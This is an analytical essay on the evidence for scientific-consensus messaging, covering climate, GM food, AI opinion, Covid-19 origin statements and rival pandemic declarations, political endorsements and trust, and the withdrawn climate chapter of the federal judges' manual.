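Critics of Cook's figure object that two-thirds of the abstracts took no position. The objection is weak because researchers rarely use an abstract to restate what their readers already accept, and far fewer papers counted as neutral when their authors rated the full text. In 2014 the economist Richard Tol criticised the sampling and the ratings and put the figure closer to 91%, though he accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supports human-caused warming. Cook's team replied that Tol's correction implied the existence of about 300 papers rejecting human-caused warming, which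 nobody could find.

A better criticism is that only 64 of the endorsing abstracts stated explicitly that humans had caused most of the warming, while the rest made a vaguer claim or merely implied one. The usual slogan also presents a share of papers as a share of scientists. Neither problem casts much doubt on the finding, because later literature reviews have put agreement between 97% and 99.9%. But the number measures agreement only on whether humans are changing the climate, not on how bad the effects will be or what governments should do.

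### The gateway belief model

Van der Linden and his co-authors proposed that a consensus message works in steps. People who hear it raise their estimate of scientific agreement, which strengthens their own belief that the climate is changing and that humans are responsible. Those beliefs make them more worried, and the beliefs and worry together increase their support for public action.

To test the chain, they asked 1,104 Americans for their estimates and opinions at the start and end of an online survey. In between, most participants saw some version of the 97% message, such as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor, and a control group did not. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points relative to the control group. The published coefficients show how much this increase affected the later steps. Each is the change in an outcome, on a 100-point scale,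 associated with a one-point change in an earlier step.

| Outcome | Calculation | Implied change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | Measured directly | 12.8 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 12.8 × 0.12 | 1.5 |
| Belief that humans are the cause | 12.8 × 0.15 | 1.9 |
| Worry | 12.8 × 0.07 + 1.5 × 0.07 + 1.9 × 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Support for public action | 1.5 × 0.08 + 1.9 × 0.08 + 1.3 × 0.19 | 0.5 |

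By the end of the chain, a large correction about what scientists think has become half a point of extra support for action.

Even that half point is less certain than the 12.8. The researchers randomly chose who saw the message, so the message must have caused the difference in estimates, but they could not randomly choose whose estimate would rise. People who raised their estimate also tended to become more worried, but some of them may have done both because they were more agreeable or quicker to guess what the researchers hoped to see.

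Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, tested the 97% message on New Zealand psychology students. It raised their average estimate of scientific agreement from 79% to 92%. But their belief in human-caused climate change was not really different from the control group's, at 5.47 against 5.44 on a seven-point scale. The same data still produced a statistically significant effect of 0.16 points through perceived agreement. Kerr and Wilson take this as support for the model and suggest that the students already believed too strongly to move much further. That may be right, but the 0.03-point difference between the groups matters more than the 0.16-point indirect effect when deciding whether to pay for a campaign.

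### Larger tests

The best summary of effects on belief is *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis that pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified (GM) food and vaccination. It compared people who had seen a consensus message with people who had not, so its results do not depend on the gateway model's later links. A single message had an average effect of g = 0.55 on perceived agreement among scientists and g = 0.12 on belief in the fact itself.

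Multiplying g by the standard deviation of answers on a survey scale gives the effect in points on that scale. In Kerr and Wilson's control group, the standard deviation was 0.80 for belief in climate change, measured on a seven-point scale, and about 17 percentage points for estimates of agreement. An effect of 0.12 on belief is therefore about a tenth of a point, the same average change as if one person in ten moved up one point and the rest didn't move. An effect of 0.55 on estimates of agreement is about nine percentage points. The general public holds more varied opinions than psychology students do, so the same g would mean somewhat more points in a national sample.

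The effect on belief was small but consistent. The analysis implied that a new experiment would probably find an effect between 0.04 and 0.20. But in the seven experiments whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, the average was only 0.08, and the margin of error included zero. Only two experiments concerned vaccines, which is too few to draw a useful conclusion about them.

Most of this research was American, but *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) recruited 10,527 people on six continents. The 97% message again substantially corrected estimates of scientific agreement (by 0.47 standard deviations). It slightly increased belief that the climate is changing (0.06), belief that humans are the cause (0.10) and worry (0.05). The effect on support for public action was 0.02, and the data weakly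 favoured no effect. About two-thirds of the participants had degrees, and the national samples ranged from nine people in Lebanon to 634 in Germany, so the results are weak evidence about any single country.

A third group also read that 88% of climate experts call climate change a crisis. This did not further increase their worry or their support for action. Participants had underestimated agreement on human-caused warming by an average of 12 percentage points, but agreement that climate change is a crisis by only four, so they had less to learn from the second figure.

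Rode, Remshard and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model*. They combined nine studies with 12,975 participants to test the whole chain at once, and found that the message increased belief, worry and support for public action. This conflicts less with the 27-country result than it seems to, because the 2025 analysis estimated how much support changes along the chain, which can detect an effect too small to show up when researchers compare the two groups directly. The analysis also shares the chain's weakness, since nobody randomised the later links. Van der Linden, who developed the model, co-wrote both papers.

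Tschötschel points out in *What is the Impact of Consensus Messages in Germany?* that seven of the nine studies were American. Two German studies, one of them Tschötschel's own, found almost no effect on attitudes, probably because Germans already knew more about the consensus and supported climate policy more strongly. Tschötschel also describes a more encouraging German experiment from 2026, in which 943 people watched an educational video about climate change. Those who had first seen the 97% message learned more from the video. For a scientific body that wants people to understand a subject, better learning may be a better reason to mention the consensus than a gain of a fraction of a point in policy support.

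The hardest test so far is a megastudy, an experiment that compares many messages under the same conditions. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six strategies shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes.

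According to notes on the paper on Fabio Giglietto's website, one of the consensus messages had the largest effect on belief in climate change, 3.12 points, or about 14% of the gap between the parties. It also reduced donations by 3.95 points. ScienceUpFirst, a Canadian campaign against misinformation, says that the most successful message combined the consensus with a warning about fake debates that obscure it, so we can't tell from this result what the percentage of scientists who agree would have achieved alone. One negative result on donations is limited evidence, but it does count against assuming that belief leads to costly action.

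### Kahan's objections

Dan Kahan has been the model's most persistent critic. His work on identity-protective reasoning predicts that people will resist experts whose views are unwelcome. In an experiment published in 2011, he and two colleagues found that people were more likely to regard a scientist as an expert when the scientist's position fit their own values. If people choose their experts this way, telling them what experts think may only start an argument about who counts as an expert.

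Kahan also argued that years of publicity about the consensus had hardly changed public awareness of it. Van der Linden and colleagues answered that the earlier campaigns had reached too few people and competed with a growing supply of misinformation. The share of Americans who thought that more than 90% of scientists agreed rose slowly, from 12% in 2014 to about 20% by 2020, and nobody knows how much of the increase came from consensus messages.

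The third dispute was statistical. Landrum and Slater note that in 2017 Kahan challenged the 2015 study's methods and conclusions. He reanalysed the data and reported that people who saw the message did not end up with significantly different beliefs, or more support for action, than people who didn't. The original team disputed his finding on beliefs. On support for action, they replied that their model predicts an indirect effect and that the data showed one. They then repeated the experiment on 6,301 Americans, and *The gateway belief model* (2019) reports that the predicted chain appeared again.

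Kahan seems to have been right that the 2015 study was poor evidence of an effect on policy support. The later comparison of 27 countries found no clear effect on policy support. The evidence on belief is against him, however, because the average effect across 40 comparisons of randomised groups is small but clearly above zero.

Participants might also remember the 97% figure and simply repeat it a few minutes later. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* tested this by treating every answer at or near 97% as mere repetition, and still found that the message corrected people's estimates. People who answered exactly 97% also changed their own beliefs slightly more than the others, which would be odd if they were only repeating the number.

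Kahan's remaining doubt is whether laboratory results hold outside the laboratory, where people hear rival claims from politicians they trust. There is very little evidence on this. In *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), beliefs shifted after research assistants read a script to people on their doorsteps, but only 158 people took part. Nobody has yet shown that a real campaign changed a country's beliefs.

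### Conservatives and backfire

A message backfires if it moves people away from the position it describes. A 2019 study of climate sceptics found that a consensus message made Republicans and independents angrier and more inclined to argue back, a response psychologists call reactance. Van der Linden and colleagues disputed the result. A 2021 study again found reactance, mainly among Republicans.

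Telling conservatives that climate scientists agree may annoy them, but it does not appear to change their minds for the worse. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 American experiments with 19,200 participants to measure the message's effect on attitudes. The average effect was g = 0.11 for liberals, 0.08 for moderates and 0.06 for conservatives. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but there were too few experiments to detect small ones. The estimate for conservatives was positive, but its margin of error included zero, so the message may do little or nothing for them.

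When researchers measure perceived scientific agreement instead of attitudes, the message often has a larger effect on conservatives than on liberals. This happened among Republicans in the 2015 experiment and among right-leaning people in the 27-country test, where the message also worked better on people who distrusted climate scientists. Both groups started with lower estimates of agreement, so they had more room to raise them.

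There may still be exceptions in particular countries. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes a separate experiment with more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, in which a consensus message raised support for climate policy in Romania and lowered it in Canada. With that many countries and several messages tested, a few odd results will turn up by chance.

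### What agreement suggests about the scientists

Near-unanimity among scientists could mean that they are competent and the evidence is clear, or that their field punishes dissent. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) investigated which explanation people infer. They showed Americans five hypothetical survey results, in which 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists accepted human-caused climate change. For each result, participants gave their own belief about human-caused climate change and rated the skill and bias of the scientists on both sides.

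In the control group of 847 people, each additional percentage point of agreement among scientists raised belief by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists in the majority by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. Changes in these perceptions accounted for 45% of the message's effect on belief, mostly through perceived skill, but the proportion was 40% in a second sample and only 9% in a third.

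Participants' responses varied a good deal around the averages. About a quarter believed less in human-caused climate change as the level of agreement rose. When it rose from 97% to 99%, 54% lowered their belief. A change that small should raise belief by only about half a point, so some of those drops must come from people placing a slider imprecisely. It is harder to explain the quarter whose belief fell across the whole range this way, and they could easily go unnoticed in a meta-analysis that reports only averages.

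Two further groups read a paragraph about climate scientists before seeing the survey results. The paragraph on the long history of climate science raised belief by a further 2.4 points and made the majority seem more skilled. The paragraph on institutional safeguards against bias was meant to make the scientists seem less biased, but it hardly did so, and its effect on belief was less certain. This suggests that a scientific body should explain how its members reached agreement as well as how many of them agree. This is also more honest, because readers can then judge whether the agreement means anything.

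### GM food

Messages that scientists agree seem to work much the same way on GM food as on climate. Across eight experiments on GM food, van Stekelenburg and colleagues found an effect size of 0.56 on perceived agreement and 0.16 on belief. The difficulty with these messages is deciding which claims about GM food scientists agree on.

A US National Academies committee of 20 reviewed some 900 publications for the consensus study *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). It found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe than other foods. But it also found no sign in national data that GM crops had made American yields grow faster, and it reported that weeds that had evolved resistance to herbicides were a major problem for farmers. The committee warned against sweeping statements about GM crops.

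*No Scientific Consensus on GMO Safety*, a joint statement published in a journal in 2015 and signed by more than 300 researchers, had already called the claimed consensus an artificial construct. The signatories said the evidence was too scarce and contradictory to establish whether GM food was safe, but they did not say it was dangerous.

Three hundred signatures are weak evidence of scientific opinion, for the reasons that apply to any joint statement. A more informative Pew Research Center survey, published in 2015, found that 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought GM food generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. Many of those members worked in unrelated fields, so the figure does not measure expert opinion as Cook's does. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that no broad agreement exists, at least on whether the food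 now on sale is safe to eat.

Many objections to GM crops concern corporate control rather than food safety. Companies patent the seeds, and in *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013) the US Supreme Court ruled that a farmer could not grow new generations of patented soybeans without permission. Some companies sell both a herbicide and the crop that tolerates it. A person who dislikes this concentration of control can accept everything the committee said about food safety and still oppose GM crops. Telling that person that scientists agree the food is safe does not address their objection, and may sound like an attempt to avoid it.

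Corporate influence also affected critics' view of the committee. Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported in 2017 that six of its 20 members had financial conflicts of interest that the report did not disclose. Other reviews have reached the same safety finding, and the conflicts do not make it wrong. But readers who already distrusted the companies had a reason to discount the agreement, much as Orchinik's participants connected agreement with bias.

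Kerr and Wilson's experiment also tested a message about GM food, and the results show that a message can persuade people whether or not it is accurate. Students read that a recent survey had found 97% of food scientists agreeing that GM food is safe to eat. Their average estimate of agreement rose from 57% to 87%, and they scored 4.37 on a seven-point scale of belief in its safety, against 4.02 in the control group. The effect was much bigger than that of the climate message. Yet Kerr and Wilson had picked 97% to match the climate message, and they acknowledge that nobody had measured the real level of agreement. They told the students about the experiment afterwards, but a campaign that did the same thing would misinform the public, even if its conclusion about safety were correct.

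### Two experiments on AI

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies the gateway model to AI in two preregistered experiments. The messages were about scientists' agreement on socially good AI, meaning AI that benefits society. They raised perceived agreement, which made people's beliefs about AI more favourable and made them more hopeful. These changes in turn increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. The path through beliefs was stronger among people who doubted that scientists could work together effectively, and the path through hope was stronger among people who thought they could.

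These results suggest that consensus messages can affect opinion on a technology that is still new to most people. They don't show how such messages affect concern about AI risk, because someone who becomes more hopeful about AI and keener to fund research may worry less about losing control of it, or just as much. The increases were also indirect, so the doubts about the later links in the climate model apply here too.

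A message about AI risk would need a measured level of agreement to report, but the 111 AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) fell into two camps. The climate experiments offer little guidance on how to describe such a division. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues counted a percentage as a consensus only if it was at least 82%. Kerr and Wilson told some students that only 63% of climate scientists accepted human-caused climate change. The students' estimates of agreement fell by 11 points, but their own belief did not change. Most of them had probably heard about climate change for years. People with less settled opinions about AI might respond more strongly to a percentage, even if it was wrong.

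## Covid-19: rival declarations, early verdicts and political endorsements

The accuracy of a consensus message depends on how far scientists actually agree. In February 2020, seven weeks after China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, 27 public health scientists wrote in The Lancet, a British medical journal, that researchers overwhelmingly agreed on where the new virus had come from. Nobody had measured that agreement, and the research was only a few weeks old.

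### The Lancet statement

In *Statement in support of the scientists, public health professionals, and medical professionals*, Calisher, Carroll and colleagues (2020) praised Chinese researchers for sharing their data and warned that rumours threatened this cooperation. They condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin" and wrote that scientists in several countries who had analysed the virus's genome "overwhelmingly conclude" that it came from wildlife. They invited others to add their names online, and about 20,000 people did.

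Some of the rumours deserved this. People claimed that the virus was a weapon, and an Indian team posted a paper suggesting that it contained pieces of HIV, then withdrew the paper within days. The genome was good evidence against such claims. The closest known relative, a bat virus, matched about 96% of its roughly 30,000 letters. The remaining differences, more than 1,100 of them, were scattered as you would expect after decades of separate evolution.

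But a genome can't show whether a virus passed from an animal to a market trader or from a bat sample to a researcher, because it would look natural in both cases. The signatories did not distinguish between a designed virus and an accident with a wild one, and many readers thought they had ruled out both. The signatories also cited a letter from the presidents of the US National Academies in support, although the presidents had told the White House that researchers needed more early samples to determine the virus's origin.

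Some virologists were less certain in private. Jeremy Farrar, then head of the Wellcome Trust and one of the 27 signatories, wrote in an email on 4 February that he was "50:50" on whether the virus had passed through a laboratory. Kristian Andersen, the lead author of another paper that the signatories cited, had told colleagues that a laboratory escape was likely. Both say that further evidence changed their minds, which is how science should work, but the public saw only the conclusion. *Breaking Trust*, a review of how American health officials communicated during the pandemic, similarly criticises Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease specialist. Fauci heard about a possible laboratory origin in a meeting with eleven other scientists on 1 February 2020, yet consistently promoted the natural explanation in public.

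The signatories declared no competing interests. Peter Daszak, the zoologist who organised the letter, led the EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation that had funded and worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology for years. If the virus had escaped from the institute, his organisation might have shared the blame. Emails obtained by the campaign group US Right to Know show that Daszak drafted the letter and did not want readers to associate it with any one organisation.

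In June 2021, 16 months after publication, The Lancet asked all 27 signatories to reconsider their declarations of interests and printed a long new one for Daszak. According to Times Higher Education, the new declaration described EcoHealth's work in China, including the production of a few recombinant bat coronaviruses, but did not name the Wuhan institute. That month Daszak also withdrew from the journal's expert team on the pandemic's origins, which he had chaired. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, who led the wider commission, disbanded the team in September because other members also had ties to EcoHealth.

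By then some signatories had changed their position. Peter Palese wanted a thorough investigation, and Bernard Roizman was "convinced" that a sloppy laboratory worker had let the virus out, according to the Washington Examiner's *Daszak and scientists stand by Lancet letter condemning Wuhan lab ‘conspiracy theories’*. In a letter to The Lancet, another group of researchers asked for a "prejudice-free evaluation" of the evidence, according to the South China Morning Post's *Jury still out on lab-leak Covid-19 origins, researchers say in Lancet letter*.

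### Where the origin question stands

Most published evidence now favours an animal origin, though official bodies disagree. The table draws on WHO (2025), CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* and Scientific American's *Lab-Leak Intelligence Reports Aren’t Scientific Conclusions*.

| Body | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's scientific advisory group, 2025 | Animals | Best supported, but inconclusive without more data |
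| US National Intelligence Council and several other agencies, 2023 | Animals | Low |
| FBI, 2023 | Laboratory | Moderate |
| US Energy Department, 2023 | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA, 2025 | Laboratory | Low |

The CIA reached its view by re-examining old intelligence and still considers both origins plausible. The WHO group studied the question for more than three years but wasn't unanimous. The Associated Press reported that one of its 27 members resigned shortly before publication and three others asked for their names to come off the report. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID’s origins* records that 23 of the original members restated the report's conclusions in Nature in February 2026.

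The strongest evidence for an animal origin concerns a market in Wuhan. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes two 2022 studies that found the earliest known cases clustered around the market, and a 2024 study that placed the virus and susceptible wild animals in the same part of it. The evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey, who worked on all three, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a pattern would arise by coincidence after a laboratory leak. His estimate depends on the early case records being representative, but critics suspect that doctors looked hardest for patients with links to the market. Nobody has found an infected animal there. China has not given WHO the early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale or laboratory safety records that WHO requested.

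Worobey reached this conclusion in a better way than the Lancet signatories did. In May 2021 he and 17 other scientists published a letter in Science asking researchers to take both explanations seriously. He then gathered evidence that made one explanation more likely.

American politicians have made the opposite mistake. In late 2024 the Republican-led House subcommittee on the pandemic concluded that a laboratory leak was the most likely origin. The virologist Robert Garry disagreed, telling Michigan Public (2026) that no laboratory was known to have had a virus similar enough to SARS-CoV-2 to have been its starting point. In 2025 the Trump administration replaced some official Covid-19 pages with the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), whose subtitle refers to the disease's "true origins". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) went further, stating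 that research Fauci's institute had funded in Wuhan was "widely viewed" as the source of the leak.

DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, checked that accusation against the 67 documents released with it. The documents confirmed what was already known, that American money had reached coronavirus research involving the institute, but none identified an American-funded virus that became the pandemic virus. One email chain showed intelligence officials rejecting Fauci as a reviewer of their assessment because people would see a conflict of interest. Tuquero (2026), in *Did Fauci’s private diary entries contradict his public stances on lab leak*, reports that the dispute continued in July 2026, when senators questioned Fauci about more than a thousand pages of private pandemic-era writings.

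The Lancet signatories may well have been right about where the virus came from, but they overstated how much anyone knew in February 2020. Although the overstatement was honest, an undisclosed conflict of interest made it look like a cover-up.

### Two declarations in ten days

In October 2020 scientists tried to settle by joint statement how governments should handle the pandemic until most people were immune. On 4 October Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard signed the Great Barrington Declaration, named after the Massachusetts town where a free-market think tank hosted them. They argued that lockdowns were damaging health through missed cancer screening, fewer childhood vaccinations and worse mental health. They also wrote that old and frail people were more than a thousand times as likely to die of Covid-19 as the young. They therefore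 proposed "focused protection", in which governments would protect the vulnerable and let everyone else return to normal at once, so that immunity would build up through infection.

Thirty-one researchers replied in The Lancet ten days later with the John Snow Memorandum, which called the plan "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". They argued that uncontrolled spread among the young would reach the old, and that nobody knew how long immunity would last. They wanted governments to suppress the virus until vaccines and better treatments arrived.

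Much of the dispute was about facts, especially whether anyone could separate the vulnerable from everyone else. A rough calculation shows how much the death toll depended on this. If each infected person infects 2.5 others, an epidemic begins to shrink once 60% of people are immune (1 − 1/2.5), which in the United States meant about 200 million people. If all of them were under 65 and 0.15% died, which is close to what estimates at the time implied, there would be 300,000 deaths even if nobody older was infected. If the virus also infected one in ten of the 55 million older Americans and killed 5% of those it infected, another 275,000 people would die. If it infected four in ten, 1.1 million older Americans would die.

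Deaths in nursing homes suggested that efforts to protect vulnerable people would often fail. Residents had accounted for roughly 40% of American Covid-19 deaths by the summer of 2020, although most homes had banned visitors. Bhattacharya and his co-authors replied that officials had never seriously tried to protect the vulnerable. They proposed measures such as frequent testing of staff and home delivery of groceries, but did not estimate how well these would work.

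The values in dispute were harder to see. Two people who agreed on every forecast could still disagree about how many months of schooling were worth giving up to prevent one death, or whether the state may confine healthy people for the sake of others. Francis Collins, who directed the NIH during the pandemic, admitted in 2023 that public health officials had attached "infinite value" to stopping the disease and none to whether they were disrupting people's lives. In Pielke's terms, governments needed honest brokers, but two groups of advocates each presented their own policy as what the science required.

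Later events supported the John Snow Memorandum more than the Great Barrington Declaration on the central question. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020, so an infection postponed by two or three months had a good chance of being much milder. The Great Barrington Declaration had said that vaccines could help but were not necessary. It was right, however, that long school closures would harm children, and the John Snow Memorandum was too pessimistic in saying that there was no evidence of lasting immunity after infection. Previous infection protected well against severe illness, though much less well against catching the virus again.

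Officials took sides quickly. Alex Azar, the US health secretary, met the three professors who wrote the declaration the day after they signed it. Three days later Collins called them "fringe epidemiologists" in an email to Fauci and asked for "a quick and devastating published take down". In Parliament the British health secretary, Matt Hancock, called the declaration's two central claims "emphatically false". Some of the criticism was sound, but "fringe" was the wrong word for three professors at leading universities. When the email became public in 2021, it helped persuade their supporters that officials had suppressed a debate. Bhattacharya became director of the NIH in 2025.

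Both camps also used signatures as evidence. More than 900,000 people signed the declaration online, the great majority of them members of the public. It listed tens of thousands of doctors as signatories, well under 1% of the more than ten million worldwide. Sky News found that the list of medical signatories had included "Dr Johnny Bananas" and "Dr Person Fakename". The memorandum gathered about 7,000 signatures from scientists and health workers.

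John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist who had himself criticised lockdowns, tried to compare the signatories' scientific standing instead. In a 2022 paper in BMJ Open, he found that the leading signatories on both sides included many highly cited scientists, but that the memorandum's had far larger followings on Twitter. He suggested that this made their position look more dominant than it was. His comparison is good evidence against dismissing either group as cranks, but weak evidence of which view most epidemiologists held, because neither a few dozen prominent signatories nor 900,000 volunteers are a random sample. Governments would have learned far more from a survey of randomly chosen epidemiologists, with separate questions about the forecasts and the policies. Joint statements on AI risk have the same sampling problem.

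### Nature's endorsement and the protest letter

On 14 October 2020, the same week as the memorandum, Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. Its editors argued that President Trump had ignored evidence and undermined the government's scientific agencies.

Floyd Jiuyun Zhang tested the effect of the endorsement in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). In the summer of 2021 he recruited 4,260 Americans, including supporters of both candidates. A randomly chosen half read about the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted Nature much less as a source of scientific information than those who read about the design. When offered articles about Covid-19 from several sources, they requested Nature's more than a third less often. They also trusted American scientists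 in general less, though this difference was smaller.

Biden supporters' trust rose slightly, mostly by too little to distinguish from chance, and Zhang found little sign that anyone changed their opinion of either candidate. The endorsement therefore lost the journal readers among the people it most needed to inform, and did not measurably help Biden. But Zhang measured the effects minutes after people read the message, and nobody knows how long they lasted. Few Americans read Nature, so most Trump supporters probably never heard of the endorsement outside the experiment.

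Nature's editors discussed the study in 2023 and stood by their decision, arguing that silence was not an option when a candidate threatened science. That view is reasonable, but it is a reason to accept the damage and doesn't show that the damage is small.

Supporting a policy seems to harm a scientist's credibility less than supporting a candidate. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a post by a fictional climate scientist, varying how far he went beyond reporting evidence. He kept his credibility when he called for action on climate change, or even for limits on emissions from coal plants, but lost some when he called for more nuclear power stations. The study tested only one scientist and one post, but it suggests that scientists can advocate some policies without ruining their reputations.

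In June 2020, during the US protests against the police killing of George Floyd, more than 1,200 health professionals and others signed an open letter started by infectious disease specialists at the University of Washington. They wrote that they did not condemn the protests as risky for spreading the virus, and supported them as vital to public health because racism also kills. They recommended masks and distancing, and added that their support should not be read as approval of other gatherings, particularly protests against lockdowns.

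The letter mixed a factual claim about risk with a moral claim about the cause, though a protest's cause does not affect how the virus spreads. The signatories could have said that outdoor protests carried some risk and that they thought the cause was worth it. That would have left other people free to apply the same reasoning to a church service or a funeral. A study by Dhaval Dave and colleagues, issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research that month, found no sign that the protests had sped up the growth of cases in the cities where they took place, partly because other residents stayed at home more. This finding supports the signatories' view of the risk, but they could not have known it when they wrote. Commentators often cite the letter as a turning point in trust, and it may have been one for some conservatives, but the evidence is anecdotal, and no well-known study has isolated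 the letter's effect.

### Trust in scientists by party

Surveys show that Republicans lost confidence in scientists during the pandemic. Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. In January 2019, more than 80% of people in each party had at least a fair amount. The later figures include people who lean towards a party.

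| Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 91% | 85% | 6 |
| October 2023 | 86% | 61% | 25 |
| October 2024 | 88% | 66% | 22 |
| October 2025 | 90% | 65% | 25 |

Republicans' confidence in scientists fell by 24 points in three and a half years and has recovered only slightly. About two-thirds still have at least a fair amount of confidence, so Republicans in general have not turned against scientists. But in the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll, the share of Republicans with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community fell from 45% in 2018 to 34% in 2021, while the Democratic share rose to 64% before falling back the next year.

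We can't tell from these figures which episode lowered confidence. Republicans' confidence stood at 85% two months after the Lancet statement appeared, so the statement can't have done much immediate harm, although later revelations about it may have. The protest letter, the two declarations, Nature's endorsement, changing advice on masks, school closures and vaccine mandates all came between the surveys of 2020 and 2023. Trump and other Republican politicians were also attacking Fauci by the summer of 2020, and many voters would have followed their lead even if scientists had made no mistakes. Americans without degrees, who tend to trust scientists less, had also been moving towards the Republicans, which would lower the party's average even if nobody's trust in scientists changed.

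Zhang's experiment shows that an endorsement can reduce trust, but it doesn't show how much of the national decline came from one. Nobody collected the data needed to estimate that at the time, namely who had heard of each episode and how their trust changed afterwards.

### Speaking before the evidence is in

The best defence of the scientists who spoke early is that waiting can also do harm. Mike Ryan, who led WHO's emergency response, told reporters in March 2020, "If you need to be right before you move, you will never win." A government that waits for conclusive evidence on school closures has in practice decided to keep schools open. Even the Lancet statement had an urgent purpose. A Chinese team had published the genome on 11 January, and vaccine designers had started work within days, so anything that made Chinese scientists less willing to share data could have led to deaths.

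This justifies speaking early but not claiming more certainty than the evidence allows. The Lancet signatories could have thanked their colleagues and rejected the bioweapon claims while saying that nobody yet knew how the first person caught the virus. Some questions were also more urgent than others. Advice on masks could not wait, but the question of the virus's origin could, because doctors treated patients the same way wherever it had come from.

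Official inquiries have mostly criticised how governments obtained and explained scientific advice. The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in July 2024, found that advisers before the pandemic had too little freedom to dissent and that "groupthink" had often undermined their advice. It recommended bringing in outsiders to challenge the advice. The Australian government's inquiry reported three months later that people had wanted to see the evidence and reasons behind decisions. It concluded that trust had fallen and that many Australians would probably not accept the same restrictions again. Neither inquiry could measure how much more trust governments would have kept if they had been more candid.

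Experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty does little harm to trust, and that false certainty can do more harm later. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found in five experiments, one of them on the BBC's website, that giving a range around a number reduced people's trust in it only slightly. In 2022 Eleonore Batteux and colleagues showed a few hundred British adults a government announcement about a Covid-19 vaccine that either sounded certain or admitted uncertainty, then gave them conflicting information about how well the vaccine worked. Trust in the government and willingness to be vaccinated fell further among those who had read the confident version.

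## The climate chapter in the American judges' manual, 2025 to 2026

A conflict of interest damaged the Lancet statement even though its signatories may have been right about the virus. A similar problem arose in 2026 over the climate science chapter in the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), which helps federal judges understand technical testimony. The National Academies produce the manual with the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts. Both withdrew the chapter within eight months of publishing it.

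### The manual and the climate lawsuits

The Center issued the first edition in 1994, a year after the *Daubert* ruling made trial judges responsible for screening expert testimony. The fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025. It had 1,682 pages, more than 90 of them on climate science, according to the news organisation ProPublica. Earlier editions had no climate chapter. The retired federal judge Nancy Gertner recalls in Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges, Attorneys General Say* (2026) that she used the manual to supplement, and sometimes replace, what the lawyers told her. A company can't cross-examine the people who wrote the manual, as it can the other side's expert.

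Cities, states and tribes are suing fossil fuel companies over damage from climate change. One lawsuit seeks more than $51.5 billion for a deadly heat wave, as Hiar, Clark and Harvey (2026) report in *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report*. The companies dispute whether warming caused a particular injury and whether a particular company should pay for it. They rarely deny that humans are warming the planet, and in 2018 a lawyer for Chevron told a court that the company accepted the scientific consensus.

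Attribution science addresses the first of these disputes. Researchers run climate models with and without human emissions and compare how often an event such as a heat wave occurs. Suppose a heat wave now has a 2% chance of happening in any given year and would have had a 0.5% chance without the emissions. The emissions have made it four times as likely, so they account for three-quarters of the present risk (1 − 0.5/2). Epidemiologists use the same calculation for smoking and lung cancer.

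But a court can't decide from the calculation alone what to do about a company that sold, say, 3% of the fuel, because whether the company or its customers are responsible for those emissions is a legal question. A guide for judges has to explain the science without deciding the case, and much of the dispute was about whether this one went too far into the legal questions.

### From publication to removal

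House Republicans complained first. In a letter of 14 January 2026, the House Judiciary Committee (2026) asked the Center about possible coordination with the Environmental Law Institute, a research group that runs a climate education programme for judges. On 29 January, 27 Republican state attorneys general, led by John McCuskey of West Virginia, demanded that the Center withdraw the chapter at once.

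The Center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, removed the climate chapter on 6 February and told McCuskey in a single sentence, without giving reasons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026). The attorneys general had complained that the chapter put "a thumb on one side of the scale". McCuskey called its removal a "win for domestic energy production", which suggests that neutrality wasn't the only concern.

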